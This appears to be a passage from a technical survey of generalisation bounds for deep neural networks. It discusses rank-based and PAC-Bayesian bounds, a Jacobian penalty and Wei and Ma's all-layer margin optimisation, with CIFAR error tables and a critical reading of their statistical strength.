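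*Position* (2025) also objects that many measures are fragile, since small changes to training that barely affect a network's performance can change a measure drastically. It also finds that some failures of norm-based bounds as the dataset grows resemble a recent prediction for linear regression, a much simpler setting where norms can also change with the amount of data. This suggests that the growth Nagarajan and Kolter saw may not be specific to deep networks.

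### Newer bounds

Two papers from 2026 try to make bounds tighter by using more information about the trained network. The bound in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* depends on how many directions the values in each hidden layer occupy. Informally, and without constants and logarithms, it limits the generalisation gap to

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,\rho_{l-1}},$$

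where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $\rho_{l-1}$ is the effective rank of the values entering it. The effective rank counts only directions in which the values vary enough to matter at the chosen accuracy. If a layer has 512 units but its values on the training images lie close to a ten-dimensional plane, the effective rank is about 10.

For ten layers of width 512 and 50,000 examples, the formula gives about 10 if every layer uses all 512 directions. An effective rank of 10 reduces it to 1.4, and an effective rank of 2 to 0.64. The bound can therefore be informative only if training compresses the hidden values very strongly. The paper reports such compression in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, where most layers had an effective rank close to zero. Larger models often compressed more, so the bound fell as the models grew, which is the right direction, unlike the spectral-norm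 bound in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

The theory covers only fully connected networks, so the residual network serves just as an illustration. Calculating the bound from training data alone also requires that the important directions in those data match those in the wider population. The paper leaves open how to verify this from simpler properties of the hidden values.

Earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds that add random noise to the weights usually add the same amount to every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit the noise for all of them. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* uses a matrix of sensitivities to give each weight or group of weights its own noise level. Suppose half of the squared distance the weights moved during training lies in weights that can tolerate ten times as much noise. The sum of squared distances divided by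 squared noise levels then falls by almost half, and the main term of the bound falls by about 30 per cent. This estimate leaves out what choosing a suitable prior before training adds to the bound.

The framework recovers several older bounds as special cases and gives others that are comparable or tighter. Its bounds still depend on a refined form of the network's spectral complexity, so an improvement as large as the one in this example would not be enough to fix a bound that is thousands of times too large.

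### A penalty on the Jacobians

A bound can lead to a useful way to train even if its value is meaningless. The augmented loss does not affect training, but a penalty can add the quantities in the bound to the training objective.

With the Jacobian penalty mentioned earlier, Wei and Ma minimise the average over the training examples of

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[\|J_i(x)\|^2\ge 0.1\big]\,\|J_i(x)\|^2,$$

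where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $J_i(x)$ is now the derivative of the margin with respect to a hidden layer. The factor $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ applies the cut-off. The margin is a single number, which makes $J_i(x)$ a vector and much cheaper to compute than a full Jacobian matrix.

The bound contains products of hidden-layer norms and Jacobians. Wei and Ma reasoned that normalisation layers such as BatchNorm already control the hidden-layer norms, so penalising the Jacobians should keep these products small. They applied the penalty after normalisation layers and at the end of each residual block in a 16-layer WideResNet. The table gives the test errors on CIFAR-10.

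| Setting | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with BatchNorm | 4.43% | not reported |
| Low learning rate | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| No data augmentation | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| No normalisation | 6.65% | not reported |
| LayerNorm in place of BatchNorm | 6.20% | 5.57% |

The penalty helped in all three settings where Wei and Ma reported it, but they chose these settings because generalisation usually suffers there or because BatchNorm was absent. None of the penalised networks matched the ordinary network with standard training. Similarly, in Wu and Li's experiment described earlier, a Jacobian penalty raised accuracy when the training set had only 1,000 MNIST images. Such a penalty may be most useful when other sources of regularisation are missing or data are scarce.

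Each figure comes from a single training run, and Wei and Ma tuned $\lambda$ separately for each setting. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the improvement without data augmentation is 219 fewer mistakes, too many to attribute to the chance selection of test images. The improvement at a low learning rate is 52 fewer mistakes. If the two networks' errors were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 33. Wei and Ma call the improvements statistically significant, but repeated runs would have made the smaller ones more convincing.

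Even a reliable improvement would be limited evidence for the theory, because a penalty on Jacobians changes much else about a network and may help for reasons unrelated to the bound. Jiang and colleagues also explain why adding a measure to the objective is a poor test of whether it causes good generalisation. The penalty could fail even if the measure matters, because the penalty may make the training problem harder or because ordinary training may already control the same quantity.

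### Training against perturbations in every layer

The all-layer margin led Wei and Ma to a training method that they call all-layer margin optimisation, or AMO. During training, AMO looks for small perturbations of the layers that raise the loss and teaches the network to withstand them. Ideally, it would choose the weights $\Theta$ to minimise the average over the training examples of

$$\max_{\delta}\Big[\ell\big(F_\Theta(x,\delta),y\big)-\lambda\|\delta\|^2\Big],$$

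where $F_\Theta(x,\delta)$ is the output of the network with perturbations $\delta$ in its hidden layers. The second term favours small perturbations. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so AMO uses gradient steps for each batch of training examples:

1. Set the perturbation of every layer to zero for each example in the batch.
2. Run the network. After layer $j$ produces its values $h_j$, add $\|h_j\|\delta_j$ to them. On the first pass this changes nothing.
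3. Calculate how the loss would change with each $\delta_j$, and move every $\delta_j$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Before adding the step, shrink the existing perturbation slightly to keep it small.
4. Repeat the previous two steps if more than one perturbation step is wanted.
5. Run the network with the final perturbations, and update the weights to reduce the resulting loss, along with any ordinary weight decay.

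The implementation scales each perturbation by the length of the layer's output, but the all-layer margin is defined using the length of the layer's input. In their experiments on ordinary error, Wei and Ma took only one perturbation step, of size 0.01. Since $\lambda$ shrinks the existing perturbation, which starts at zero, it has no effect in that step.

With a single step, AMO is closely related to the Jacobian penalty. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\delta_j$ is $\|h_j\|$ times its derivative with respect to $h_j$, and the perturbation is 0.01 times the result. To first order, the weight update is then the same as for the objective

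$$\ell+0.005\sum_j\|h_j\|^2\,\Big\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}\Big\|^2.$$

AMO therefore roughly penalises the product of hidden-layer norms and derivatives, the same kind of product that appears in the leading part of the bounds. It doesn't need normalisation layers to control the hidden-layer norms. It takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, because each batch needs a second forward and backward pass.

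Wei and Ma tested AMO on WideResNets with 16 and 28 layers, both ten times as wide as a standard residual network. Each cell of the table gives the validation error with ordinary training, then with AMO.

| Dataset and network | Standard setting | No data augmentation | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 4.15% → 3.42% | 9.59% → 6.74% | 9.43% → 6.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 3.82% → 3.00% | 8.28% → 6.47% | 8.17% → 6.01% |
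| CIFAR-100, 16 layers | 20.12% → 19.14% | 31.94% → 26.09% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, 28 layers | 18.85% → 17.78% | 30.04% → 24.67% | not reported |

On VGG-19, an image classifier without residual connections, AMO reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.66 to 5.06 per cent. AMO's results are stronger than those for the Jacobian penalty because AMO also improved networks with the standard training setup. Each figure is the lowest validation error at any point in a single run, which makes both methods look slightly better than they are. But AMO gave the lower error in all eleven comparisons, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were again largest without data augmentation or with false labels, although AMO could not fully replace augmentation. On the 16-layer network, the error was 6.74 per cent with AMO and no augmentation, compared with 4.15 per cent for ordinary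 training with augmentation.

The direction of the perturbations seems to matter. Dropout also perturbs the hidden layers during training, but at random, by setting some of their values to zero. Wei and Ma tuned the dropout rate and got an error of 4.04 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the 16-layer network, only slightly better than the 4.15 per cent without dropout and clearly worse than AMO's 3.42 per cent. The difference between dropout and AMO was smaller on CIFAR-100, where their errors were 19.57 and 19.14 per cent.

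AMO can also be combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs changed to raise its loss. Wei and Ma started from the method of Madry and colleagues, which changes each image in several gradient steps and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Wei and Ma's robust version of AMO perturbs the hidden layers during the same steps. It takes ten steps per batch, so shrinking the perturbations does have an effect here.

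They then attacked the networks with 50 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the robust error fell from 48.75 to 45.94 per cent for the 16-layer network and from 45.47 to 42.38 per cent for the 28-layer network. The 16-layer comparison is fairer because both networks used the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay. For the 28-layer network, Wei and Ma changed all three for AMO, partly to fit the perturbations into memory, so some of the improvement may come from those changes.

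These robust errors are not certified. Even the better network classified only about 58 per cent of the images correctly under attack, compared with the best figure of 74 per cent that Brau and colleagues give.
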